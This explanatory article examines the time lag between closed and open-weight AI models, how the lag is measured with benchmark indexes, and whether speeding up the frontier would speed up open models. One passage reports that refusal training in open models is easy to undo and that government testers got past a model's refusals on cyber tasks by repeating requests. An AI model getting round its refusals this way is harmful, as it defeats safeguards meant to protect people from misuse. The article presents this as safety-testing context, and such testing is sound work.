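# The Time Lag Between Closed and Open AI Models, and Whether a Faster Frontier Speeds Up Open Models

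## Open models, closed models and the gap in time between them

Some companies keep their large AI models on their own servers and let people use them only through an app or programming interface. These are closed models. Other companies publish open-weight models, or open models for short, as files that anyone can download, run and modify. The best open models have trailed the best closed ones since at least 2023. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open model matching it. It is currently about four to ten months, depending on the measure.

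### Model weights and what their release allows

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes, one small piece at a time, what should come next. Its output depends on its weights (or parameters), the numbers by which the function multiplies its inputs at every stage. Training starts with more or less random weights and gradually adjusts them, using a vast quantity of text and practice problems, until the outputs are good. The weights then contain whatever the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a dispatch from Xinhua, China's state news agency. At one byte each, they would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

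Running a large open model is harder than copying it because it takes a bank of specialised chips, so many people use one on somebody else's machines. This arrangement can also help the developer. Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity three days after unveiling K3 and stopped taking new subscriptions. Publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model on their own hardware.

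People often call these models "open source", which in AI mostly means open weights, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) points out. A developer can publish a model's trained weights and still keep the training data private. Some developers also attach conditions to the download, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates unrestricted releases from restricted ones in its database.

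*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists what open weights allow users to do. An organisation can run an open model privately, so that no data goes back to the developer, and it pays only for the computing. Nobody else can alter or retire the model, so it stays the same for as long as the user wants. Users can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on their own material. The Chinese screen maker BOE built a model for its factories this way, People's Daily reports, and a team in Singapore adapted Alibaba's open Qwen model to the languages of Southeast Asia.

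The same access removes most of the protections that a closed developer relies on. When someone asks a closed model for help with a cyberattack, the request passes through the developer's servers, where the developer can log it, screen it with a classifier (a second program that looks for dangerous content) and ban the account. An open model's developer can't do this when people run the model on their own computers. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, does remain, because its effects are in the weights. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and AISI describes refusals as often easy to reverse. In AISI's own cyber tests, the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

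Releasing an open model is also permanent. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can tighten the safeguards or switch it off. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old files can keep them and pass them on. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, raised the same concern in July 2026. It has a commercial interest in the issue, and some critics had accused it of wanting open models banned. Anthropic denied this, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

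Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, so the developer's last chance to act is before it publishes them. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, launched GLM-5.4 in November 2026 but held back the weights until it had completed "necessary safety hardening", as the programmer Simon Willison noted (Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*).

### The leading developers in late 2026

The frontier is the best capability that any released model has reached by a given date. It excludes models that companies keep to themselves, such as Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, which Epoch AI lists as unreleased.

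The frontier is currently closed and American. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The same two models top Epoch AI's index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Chinese companies lead among open models (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

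| Developer | Country | Recent leading model | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | No |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | No |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon | No |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.4 | Not at its launch in November; its predecessor GLM-5.3, yes |
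| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 | Alibaba promised the weights in July |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June. CAISI judged that the model probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Strictly speaking, "open" and "closed" describe models, and one company can make both. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025, and two days later launched the closed GPT-5, which scores nine points higher on Epoch AI's index. Google publishes a family of smaller open models called Gemma, and Alibaba has kept some of its Qwen models closed.

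A model can also be closed for its first days or weeks and open afterwards. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July and promised the weights for 27 July. Until then, as Axios pointed out, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run it themselves. Moonshot did the same with K3.1 Pro in October, promising in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November, and they were out by the end of that month. Anyone who measures the lag has to decide whether to use the date a model is unveiled or the date its weights are released.

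### Benchmarks and combined indexes

Judging whether one model is ahead of another requires a test, such as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, a model attempts 70 scientific research jobs by typing commands into a computer, and earns credit for a job only if its work passes every check. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran this benchmark in October, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 34%.

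A single benchmark is weak evidence of which model is better. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, the same testers ranked K3.1 Pro first, at 67%. Moonshot's own run gave it 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so which model ranked first depended on who ran the test. Epoch AI also estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better.

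Combined indexes therefore merge many benchmarks into one number per model. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages nine benchmarks, giving a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. As with IQ, a score means little by itself, and only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

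An index has the same faults as the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open models do this more aggressively. If so, open models are further behind than their scores suggest. A high score also does not mean that a model can do a job. When Hong and Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two models at the top of its index.

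### Months and points

On a graph of index score against time, one line follows the best closed model at each date and a lower line follows the best open one, and both climb. From the newest model on the open line, the lag is the distance left to the closed line, in months, and the gap in points is the distance straight up to it.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the horizontal distance, or lag, for every leading open model since 2023 as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score.

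Scores from Epoch AI make a worked example. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and at 148.2 points it was then the best open model. The first closed model at or above that level was GPT-5, at 150.0, from 7 August 2025. D − T is therefore a little under six months. The best closed model on the day of K2.5's release was GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.2, which makes a gap of 6.0 points. Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, at 156.6, and the gap widened to 8.4 points in just over three weeks. The lag of K2.5 behind GPT-5 had not moved, since both release dates were in the past. (This is a reading from one pair of models, and an average over many releases can come out higher or lower.)

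The gap in points also depends on the index. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the benchmarks in its index with harder or more private ones, and the gap between the best closed and best open models went from 3 points to 12, though no model had got better or worse. The 12-point figure counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open shortly before its weights were released. Among models that people could download at the time, the best scored 32 against the closed leader's 58, a gap of 26. A lag in months is easier to compare across indexes, and it matters to anyone who has to prepare for a capability before it becomes freely available. AISI treats the lag as preparation time for the people who defend computer networks.

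### The question

If the lag between closed and open models is fixed, a company that speeds up the closed frontier would speed up open models equally. The same abilities would become available to everyone sooner, in files that nobody can monitor or recall, and this could happen even if the company published no weights itself. Open developers may instead advance at a pace set by their own chips, money and ideas, in which case a faster frontier would leave them further behind. It is also possible that part of a speed-up would reach open models and the rest would lengthen the lag.

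## Why a fixed lag would pass frontier speed-ups on to open models

The argument that a faster frontier means faster open models has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Open models reach each level of capability a fixed time after closed models do, however fast the frontier is moving.
2. Something speeds up the frontier, such as a leading company buying many more chips.
3. Therefore open models speed up by the same amount, starting one lag later.

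The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must dispute a premise. The weak point is the phrase "however fast the frontier is moving". Past scores can show that open models have stayed some months behind, but not, by themselves, that the lag would be the same if the frontier moved at a different speed.

### The formula and a worked example

Let F(t) be the frontier's score at time t, O(t) the best open score and L the lag. The first premise then becomes:

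O(t) = F(t − L)

With a fixed lag L, the best open score today equals the best closed score one lag ago, or O(t) = F(t − L). The slope of each line is its speed in points per year, and taking slopes on both sides gives O′(t) = F′(t − L). Open models today therefore improve as fast as the frontier did one lag ago.

Suppose the frontier scores 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and gains 14 points a year, roughly its recent trend, and open models lag it by six months. Open models are then at 153, where the frontier was six months ago. Now suppose the frontier starts gaining 21 points a year today.

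| | Frontier gains 14 points a year | Frontier gains 21 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier score after two years | 188 | 202 |
| Open score after two years | 181 | 191.5 |
| Gap in points after two years | 7 | 10.5 |
| Frontier reaches 174 | Month 12 | Month 8 |
| Open models reach 174 | Month 18 | Month 14 |
| Time between those two dates | 6 months | 6 months |

The speed-up makes no difference to open models for the first six months. During that time they are matching levels that the frontier reached before it sped up, so they are at 160 in month 6 either way. After that, they also gain 21 points a year.

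The gap in points widens from 7 to 10.5 during those same six months and then stays there. It always equals the number of points the frontier gains in one lag, which is now half of 21 instead of half of 14. Somebody who looked only at scores would conclude that open models were falling behind, although they would soon be improving 50% faster than before.

Open models still reach any given level six months after closed models, but both get there earlier, and the higher the level, the more time the speed-up saves. Both reach level 174 four months earlier. They reach level 188 eight months earlier, closed models in month 16 instead of month 24 and open models in month 22 instead of month 30. They reach level 202 a year earlier.

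Someone preparing for a particular capability would therefore have the same amount of time as before between its appearance in a closed model and in an open one, but would have to start sooner. They would also have more to prepare for at once, because the frontier would add 10.5 points of new capability every six months instead of 7.

The same formula also applies to a slowdown. If the frontier gained only 7 points a year, open models would be at 170.5 after two years and would not reach 174 until month 30. If the frontier stopped improving at 160, open models would catch up in month 6 and then stop improving too, because under the formula they only match scores the frontier has already reached. That last result is hard to believe, since developers of open models also do their own research.

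Progress also comes in jumps rather than along a straight line. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes how the open Mixtral-8x7B seemed to be closing in on GPT-4 in December 2023, before OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o pulled ahead. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the frontier by four months and 8 points on average since January. On a straight line, that would mean the frontier was gaining 24 points a year, well above the long-run trend. The frontier may have been moving unusually fast in those months, or the jumps may have distorted the two averages differently. The formula is therefore better for estimating the direction and rough size of changes than for predicting when a particular model will arrive.

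### A single early release

Bringing one launch forward does much less than a lasting speed-up. Suppose a company releases its 174-point model in month 10 instead of month 12, while every later model keeps its planned date. With a fixed lag, open models reach 174 in month 16 instead of month 18. They reach later levels when they would have anyway, and the frontier still advances 14 points a year.

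Even if the early launch permanently moved the whole schedule forward by two months, open models would reach every level two months sooner but would not improve any faster. Under the lasting speed-up, the time saved keeps growing, by four months for every 14 points.

Whether an early release brings the open model forward depends on how open developers catch up. If they learn mainly by collecting the outputs of a released model, launching two months early lets them start two months sooner. If they would have caught up at the same time through published research and their own experiments, the launch date matters little. In that case, a company that holds a model back mostly shortens the period when the public has the closed model but no open equivalent.

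The Substack essay *Moonshot's Red Queen*, published after Kimi K3 was unveiled in July 2026 but before its weights were released, measures the lag both from a closed model's public release and from the end of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to the essay, there was a good case before K3 that open models trailed by six months from public release, but K3 suggested a lag closer to five months from the end of a leading lab's pre-training. Anthropic had finished pre-training its Mythos model in February and released Fable 5 in June, and K3 came in July, so Anthropic's lead measured from public release was about a month.

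One model is weak evidence for a new rule, and the author rates K3 below Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so K3 came close to them in July but did not match them. Still, the two starting points lead to different advice. The author wanted labs to consider how they should act if they expected a new capability to be public within two months, and argued that withholding it from well-meaning users might then be the larger risk.

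### Three things that "the lag is constant" can mean

People who call the lag constant may be describing the past, forecasting the future, or making a causal claim. These are easy to confuse because the same number of months can appear in all three.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) charts the scores of open and closed models and finds a "constant-ish lag" between them. This finding describes past scores and is not a forecast. The same essay says that American spending on data centres could widen the computing gap between American and Chinese companies in the near term, and with it the gap in capabilities.

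In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open model. He says this has been true for several years and thinks it will probably remain true. He relies on that lead to give well-behaved closed models time to warn people about dangerous open ones and help them prepare.

A steady past lag can support quite different forecasts. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* reached its date by extending a shrinking lag on one index until it hit zero. But when the company averaged the lag over 18 datasets, the trend was almost perfectly flat at just under five months. Extending that flat line would have predicted no catch-up, and that forecast did better, since closed models still held the top places on the main indexes in mid-November.

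The argument about speed-ups depends on the causal claim that if the frontier moved faster than it otherwise would have, open models would too. An accurate forecast isn't enough. Two imaginary groups of open developers show why the other readings can't replace the causal one.

The first group, call them copiers, can only reproduce what closed models have already done, which takes them six months. The second group, the independents, ignore closed models. They gain 14 points a year using their own chips and researchers, and they happen to have started 7 points behind the frontier. As long as the frontier also gains 14 points a year, both groups stay exactly six months behind it. Their past scores are identical, and a forecast of a six-month lag is correct for both.

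Then the frontier speeds up to 21 points a year. After two years the copiers are at 191.5, as in the table, and still six months behind. The independents are at 181, 21 points below the frontier, which passed that level 12 months earlier. Their lag keeps growing by four months a year. The pass-through, the share of the frontier's speed-up that later appears as faster open progress, is 100% for the copiers and zero for the independents.

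If the lag L changes over time, the slope of the open line becomes O′(t) = F′(t − L) × (1 − L′(t)), where L′ is the rate at which the lag grows. The independents' lag grows by four months a year, so L′ is one third. Their slope is therefore two thirds of the frontier's 21 points a year. That is 14 points, the same as their old rate, because the growing lag cancels the whole speed-up.

Real developers are presumably somewhere between the two groups. Epoch AI's "weak guess", which would fit the independents, is that the capability gap between American and Chinese models has changed little because the computing gap has changed little. It reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If the guess is right, the lag was steady because both sides' resources grew at similar rates, and the followers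 would fall further behind if the frontier sped up by buying chips faster than they could. Epoch AI also accepts that copying helps the followers considerably, so it isn't describing purely independent developers.

Frontier companies might also speed up in a way that followers don't share at all, because they can run more of the best AI systems for their own research than their competitors can. Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow over the next few years and thinks it could widen the capability gap even if the computing gap stayed the same.

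*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) includes a statistical test that bears on the causal reading. For each type of capability, it relates a developer's new model to the developer's previous model and the best rival model. If developers tracked the frontier closely, a stronger rival should predict a stronger new model. The estimated effect of the rival was −0.078, with a standard error of 0.116, so the data showed no sign of a positive effect. The effect of the developer's own previous model was 0.363. Developers did improve more in the areas where they trailed, but this seemed to depend more on how weak their last model was than on how strong the rival's was.

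This is limited evidence against the copying explanation, because the test controls for the quarter in which a model came out. That control removes anything that raised every developer's scores at the same time, including a general speed-up of the frontier. The test is better at showing whether, for example, a rival's strength in coding leads other developers to focus on coding. The data are also observational, and the analysis does not identify why developers catch up in some areas rather than others.

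### Who has made the argument

The claim that a faster frontier speeds up open models appears mostly in short pieces by people close to the technology. *Closed-Source Flagships Accelerate, Open-Source Ecosystem Forced to 'Synchronize'*, a post on a software developer's blog, argues that every big closed model now forces an open response. It says a new flagship sets a higher score to beat and also changes what people expect a model to be able to do, and open developers then have to work towards those expectations. The frontier could speed up open models this way without anyone copying anything, but the post offers this as an observation about the industry and doesn't measure it.

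In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Parker Whitfill applied the idea to AI systems that help to build their successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that this process could lock in America's lead over China, but Whitfill was not convinced. If OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8, a fast follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The follower would then be ahead after spending far less, because it never paid for the steps in between. In this scenario it inherits the leader's whole speed-up and the lag disappears. Whitfill asked whether anyone had explained how OpenAI could stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, legally or technically. Commenters suggested that leaders would more likely use their best models internally and release only weaker or narrower ones, and warned that theft of the weights could still end the lead.

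More people have argued the reverse, that followers would slow down if the leaders did. An older form of the premise appears in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a summary by the Georgetown research centre CSET of an article by its researcher Helen Toner. Some Americans feared that regulating AI at home would let China overtake the United States. Toner thought this fear was overblown, partly because Chinese language models relied heavily on American research and technology.

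The question became more pressing in 2026, when industry leaders began to talk about "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Amodei called for it in September. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would require. The usual objection is that China would not slow down.

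*America First*, from the same Substack as the essay on K3, argues against that objection. It notes that people who warn of China overtaking a slower America often also believe that Chinese models owe their progress to "cribbing" from American ones, which is in tension with the warning. If Chinese progress is "indexed to US progress", slowing American models might be enough to slow everyone, without a treaty. The leaders might even keep their advantage, since releasing new capabilities more slowly doesn't mean that internal research slows by as much.

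The author describes the essay's evidence as mostly a few interesting tweets, including accusations that K3 had borrowed from American models and one researcher's rough estimate of how much. On the other side, the author notes that Chinese labs have very talented teams and invented several techniques that American labs have since adopted. The author calls the whole idea speculation and says it would help to settle it to know what proportion of any new non-American model is "downstream" of what American models can publicly do. That proportion would roughly measure how far real developers resemble the copiers, but it wouldn't show what they would do if they had nothing left to copy.

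*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, is more confident. It counts slower Chinese progress among the benefits of a US slowdown, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil (train their own models on the outputs) and worse algorithms and models to steal.

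*How to think about slowing AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that trailing labs can make enough progress on their own to pass leaders that slow down. It argues that if all the leading labs slowed down now, they would use up their lead and be unable to slow down later, when it mattered more, because other labs would pass them and drive progress instead. Anthropic, in an essay about AI leadership in 2028, likewise treats the gap between the United States and China as something that policy can change. It says America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage and making it easier for China to catch up.

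The economist Li Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) allows for both views. In it, a follower country advances through its own research and through "diffusion" from a leader, which closes about 10.6% of the capability gap every month. The follower begins six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research and takes 12 months to catch up. Under the fixed-lag formula, it would catch up in month 6 and stop there, whereas in Gan's model it keeps advancing after it catches up.

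In this model, a leader can slow down considerably and still keep its lead, provided it stays above about 13% of its full speed, which is the pace of the follower's own research at equal capability and on the same date. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project's proposals and worked out what share of diffusion would make them consistent. He calls the result illustrative. Because he didn't estimate these figures from data, the 81% can't serve as the statistic that *America First* asked for.

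Rivals may also slow down for commercial reasons, without copying anyone. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competition between frontier labs. In the model, when one lab cuts its research to a safer level, its competitors "slow only part of the way".

Evidence that open models speed up when the frontier does would not necessarily show that they slow down when it does, or vice versa. Open developers might lack the chips to keep up with a faster frontier but have enough ideas to keep advancing when it slows. The lag would then grow when the frontier sped up and shrink when it slowed, so assuming a fixed lag would overstate how closely open models follow the frontier in both cases.

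## How the lag is measured

Researchers measure the lag in two main ways. Some place every model on a single scale and find when the closed frontier was last at the level open models have reached now. Others take benchmarks one at a time and record how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. The estimates range from four to ten months. Most of that spread comes from how each method treats uncertain scores and from whether developers could have trained on the test questions.

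### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A simple average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because models take different tests. A model that gets 60% on a hard test may be more capable than one that gets 90% on an easy test. The index deals with this by estimating the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which uses one formula:

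score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The less the tasks vary in difficulty, the steeper the slope. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

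On the paper's original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88% for GPT-5. If the difficulty were 0, both would score over 99%, so the benchmark would show almost nothing about which model was better.

A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and real scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with three results or fewer. The capabilities of two models can be compared even if one was tested only on old benchmarks and the other only on new ones, because other models were tested on both.

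The results determine only the differences between models. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a chosen zero point and unit. The paper sets these by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index stretches this scale so that the 0.84 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 become 20 points. The paper's estimate of frontier progress, 0.55 units a year, then becomes about 13 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has since calculated for the period from September 2024.

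When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with about a 50% success rate. By that estimate, a model 8 points ahead of another can handle tasks about three times as long.

A single index score hides differences between a model's skills. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A lag on the index is therefore an average across skills, and it depends on which benchmarks are included. The overall trend is fairly robust to that choice. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the frontier's estimated speed mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year.

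The program fits all the results together, so each new result can also slightly change older models' scores. OpenAI's o3 scores 147.3 in one Epoch AI table and 147.1 in another. A shift this small can change which of two very close models is ahead, even though nobody has retested either.

### Epoch AI's estimate for January to May 2026

The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May 2026 is an average over 148 days. The calculation has four steps:

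1. Pick a day between 1 January and 28 May 2026 and find the open model with the highest score by then.
2. Go back along the frontier to the last date when the leading model was not significantly better than that open model.
3. Count the days between the two dates.
4. Do this for every day in the period and take the average.

The second step is the difficult one because the scores are uncertain. For example, Epoch AI's interval for the open model Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At its recent pace, the frontier would take about nine months to advance that far.

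Epoch AI uses bootstrap resampling to estimate how much each model's score depends on which benchmark results happened to be available. It repeatedly draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and refits the whole index each time. Within each refitted version, it compares the open model with past frontier models, because an unusual draw can raise or lower both scores together without changing which model is ahead.

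The open model needs to come out ahead in only 5% of the versions to count as having caught up. This rule gives the average lag of four months. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average becomes six months.

The 5% rule is a reasonable way to test whether two models are distinguishable, but it favors open models when the result is uncertain, so four months is a low estimate. A model with the higher best estimate would win roughly half the versions, so six months is closer to a neutral figure. A rule that favored closed models to the same degree would require open models to win 95% of the versions, and would give a lag longer than six months.

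The lenient rule also favours models with only a handful of test results. Their scores vary widely between versions, so they can more easily win in 5% of them. Further testing could lengthen such a model's measured lag even if its best estimate stayed the same.

### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. At 151.6 points, it was the best open model in Epoch AI's table. These are the closed models that set new highs between GPT-5 and that date:

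| Closed model | Release date | Score | Compared with K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 1.6 lower |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 | 1.4 lower |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 1.9 higher |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 2.6 higher |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 4.3 higher |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 5.0 higher |
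| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 6.1 higher |

Other closed models from the same months, such as GPT-5.1 at 149.7 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9, scored below K2.6 and did not move the frontier.

By best estimates, K2.6 was better than every closed model before Gemini 3 Pro. The frontier was last below K2.6's level on 17 November 2025, so the lag was five months on the day K2.6 was released. Counting from GPT-5's release in August would overstate the lag at more than eight months, because K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5.

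The 5% rule could give a shorter lag. Gemini 3 Pro is less than two points ahead of K2.6 and their intervals overlap heavily, so K2.6 may well beat it in at least 5% of the versions. In that case the lag starts just before GPT-5.2 Pro came out and is a little over four months. If K2.6 also beat GPT-5.2 Pro in 5% of the versions, the lag would fall to two and a half months. A small difference in how often one model beats another can therefore change the lag by nearly two months.

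The lag also grows between open model releases. On 28 May, K2.6 was still the best open model with a score, and its lag had grown from five months to more than six. Epoch AI's daily average includes this growth, but a calculation that uses only release dates, like the D − T formula, leaves it out.

These figures can be checked against the average gap over the same period, which was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). At 14 points a year, the frontier gains 8 points in about 7 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12), which is closer to the six-month figure than to the four-month one. The ends of the interval correspond to 6 and a little over 9 months.

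The 5% rule shortens the lag in months, but Epoch AI makes no similar allowance when it calculates the gap in points. This helps to explain why a four-month lag and an 8-point gap seemed to imply that the frontier was gaining 24 points a year. With a six-month lag, the same gap implies 16 points a year, near the long-run trend. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, has a similar mismatch, with a three-month lag and a gap of about 7 points.

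### Timing when models cross score thresholds

The second method measures the lag on each benchmark separately, without a combined index. A May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks set a series of thresholds on each one, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first to cross several thresholds that the open model DeepSeek R1 then crossed on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months.

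Most benchmarks have not been run on every important model. If nobody tested the open model that would have crossed a threshold first, the lag is measured to a later open model and looks too long. If an early closed model is missing, the lag is measured from a later closed model and looks too short. The analysts therefore rejected a threshold when a missing model would probably have changed the result substantially. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the analysts sometimes overruled it, always to include a data point it had rejected. They also counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, so that one big jump across many thresholds would not dominate the results.

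About 110 data points remained. Nine of the benchmarks are public, so anyone, including a developer, can read the questions. The other eight are private, meaning their owners keep at least some questions secret. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

| Measure | Lag in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Index, open model ahead in at least 5% of versions | 4 months |
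| Index, open model has the higher best estimate | 6 months |
| Index, 8-point gap converted at 14 points a year | 7 months |
| Thresholds on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Thresholds on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The most likely reason for the difference is that open developers train more heavily towards public tests, either deliberately, by training on similar questions, or accidentally, by failing to remove copies of the test questions from their training data. Both raise a model's score on public tests more than its score on questions its developer has never seen. Closed developers may do the same, so the difference between the two lags reflects only how much more open models benefit.

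The two sets of benchmarks also test different skills, which complicates the comparison. Open models were furthest behind in reasoning, and all three reasoning benchmarks are private. The analysts thought that privacy probably mattered more than the skill tested, but they had too few benchmarks to separate the two effects.

Ho and colleagues tested for something similar and found a much smaller effect. They compared models' capabilities on 9 benchmarks that major developers had used to advertise their models and 10 that they had not. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, equal to two or three months of frontier progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. But this result averages open and closed models together, so it would be small even if open developers tuned their models heavily and closed developers did not. The researchers also sorted benchmarks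 by whether developers reported results on them, not by whether the questions were secret, so FrontierMath, a set of very hard, private mathematics problems, counted as advertised.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later test, from September 2026, that used photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models trailed closed ones by about 7 months, which is between the public and private figures.

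### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

The lag between o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 is 4.3 months. It could be dated to September 2024, when the closed model came out, or to January 2025, when the open model matched it.

The backward-looking lag is how long ago closed models were at the level of today's best open model, and the forward-looking lag is how long open models will take to reach the level of today's best closed model. Dating the lag to January 2025 gives the backward-looking measure, while dating it to September 2024 gives the forward-looking one. People preparing for a new capability usually want the forward-looking lag, but nobody can know it until an open model has caught up. Epoch AI's estimate and the threshold analysis are both backward-looking.

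Averaging only the gaps that have already closed would underestimate the forward-looking lag. Suppose open models take 4 months to reach half of all thresholds and 12 months to reach the other half, so the true average is 8. Of the thresholds that closed models first crossed 6 months ago, open models have reached only the 4-month half, so the completed gaps average 4 months. Estimating the life expectancy of people born in 2000 from those who have already died would give too low a figure for the same reason.

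This error is worst for the most recent closed models, so it can make the lag appear to shrink when it hasn't changed. One remedy is to keep the unfinished gaps in the calculation and record each as "at least six months", or however long it has lasted. The threshold analysis avoids the problem by dating each gap by when it closed, so its figure for May 2026 is comparable with its figures for earlier dates.

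The backward-looking lag leaves out any difficult skill on which open models are making no progress. Once an open model improves on that skill, a very long gap appears in the measure all at once.

One release can also produce several lags. Suppose DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, had scored 40% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and so crossed several thresholds on the same day. Closed models had crossed the highest of these about five months earlier, in November 2025, and the lower ones up to nine months earlier. All of these lags could become data points, although V4-Pro itself would have been only about five months behind. The method measures how long open models took to reach each threshold after closed models did, which can be longer than the lag between the newest open model and the frontier.

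### Errors and their direction

Training towards public tests makes the lag look shorter than it is. This affects the index as well as the public thresholds, because the index includes many public benchmarks.

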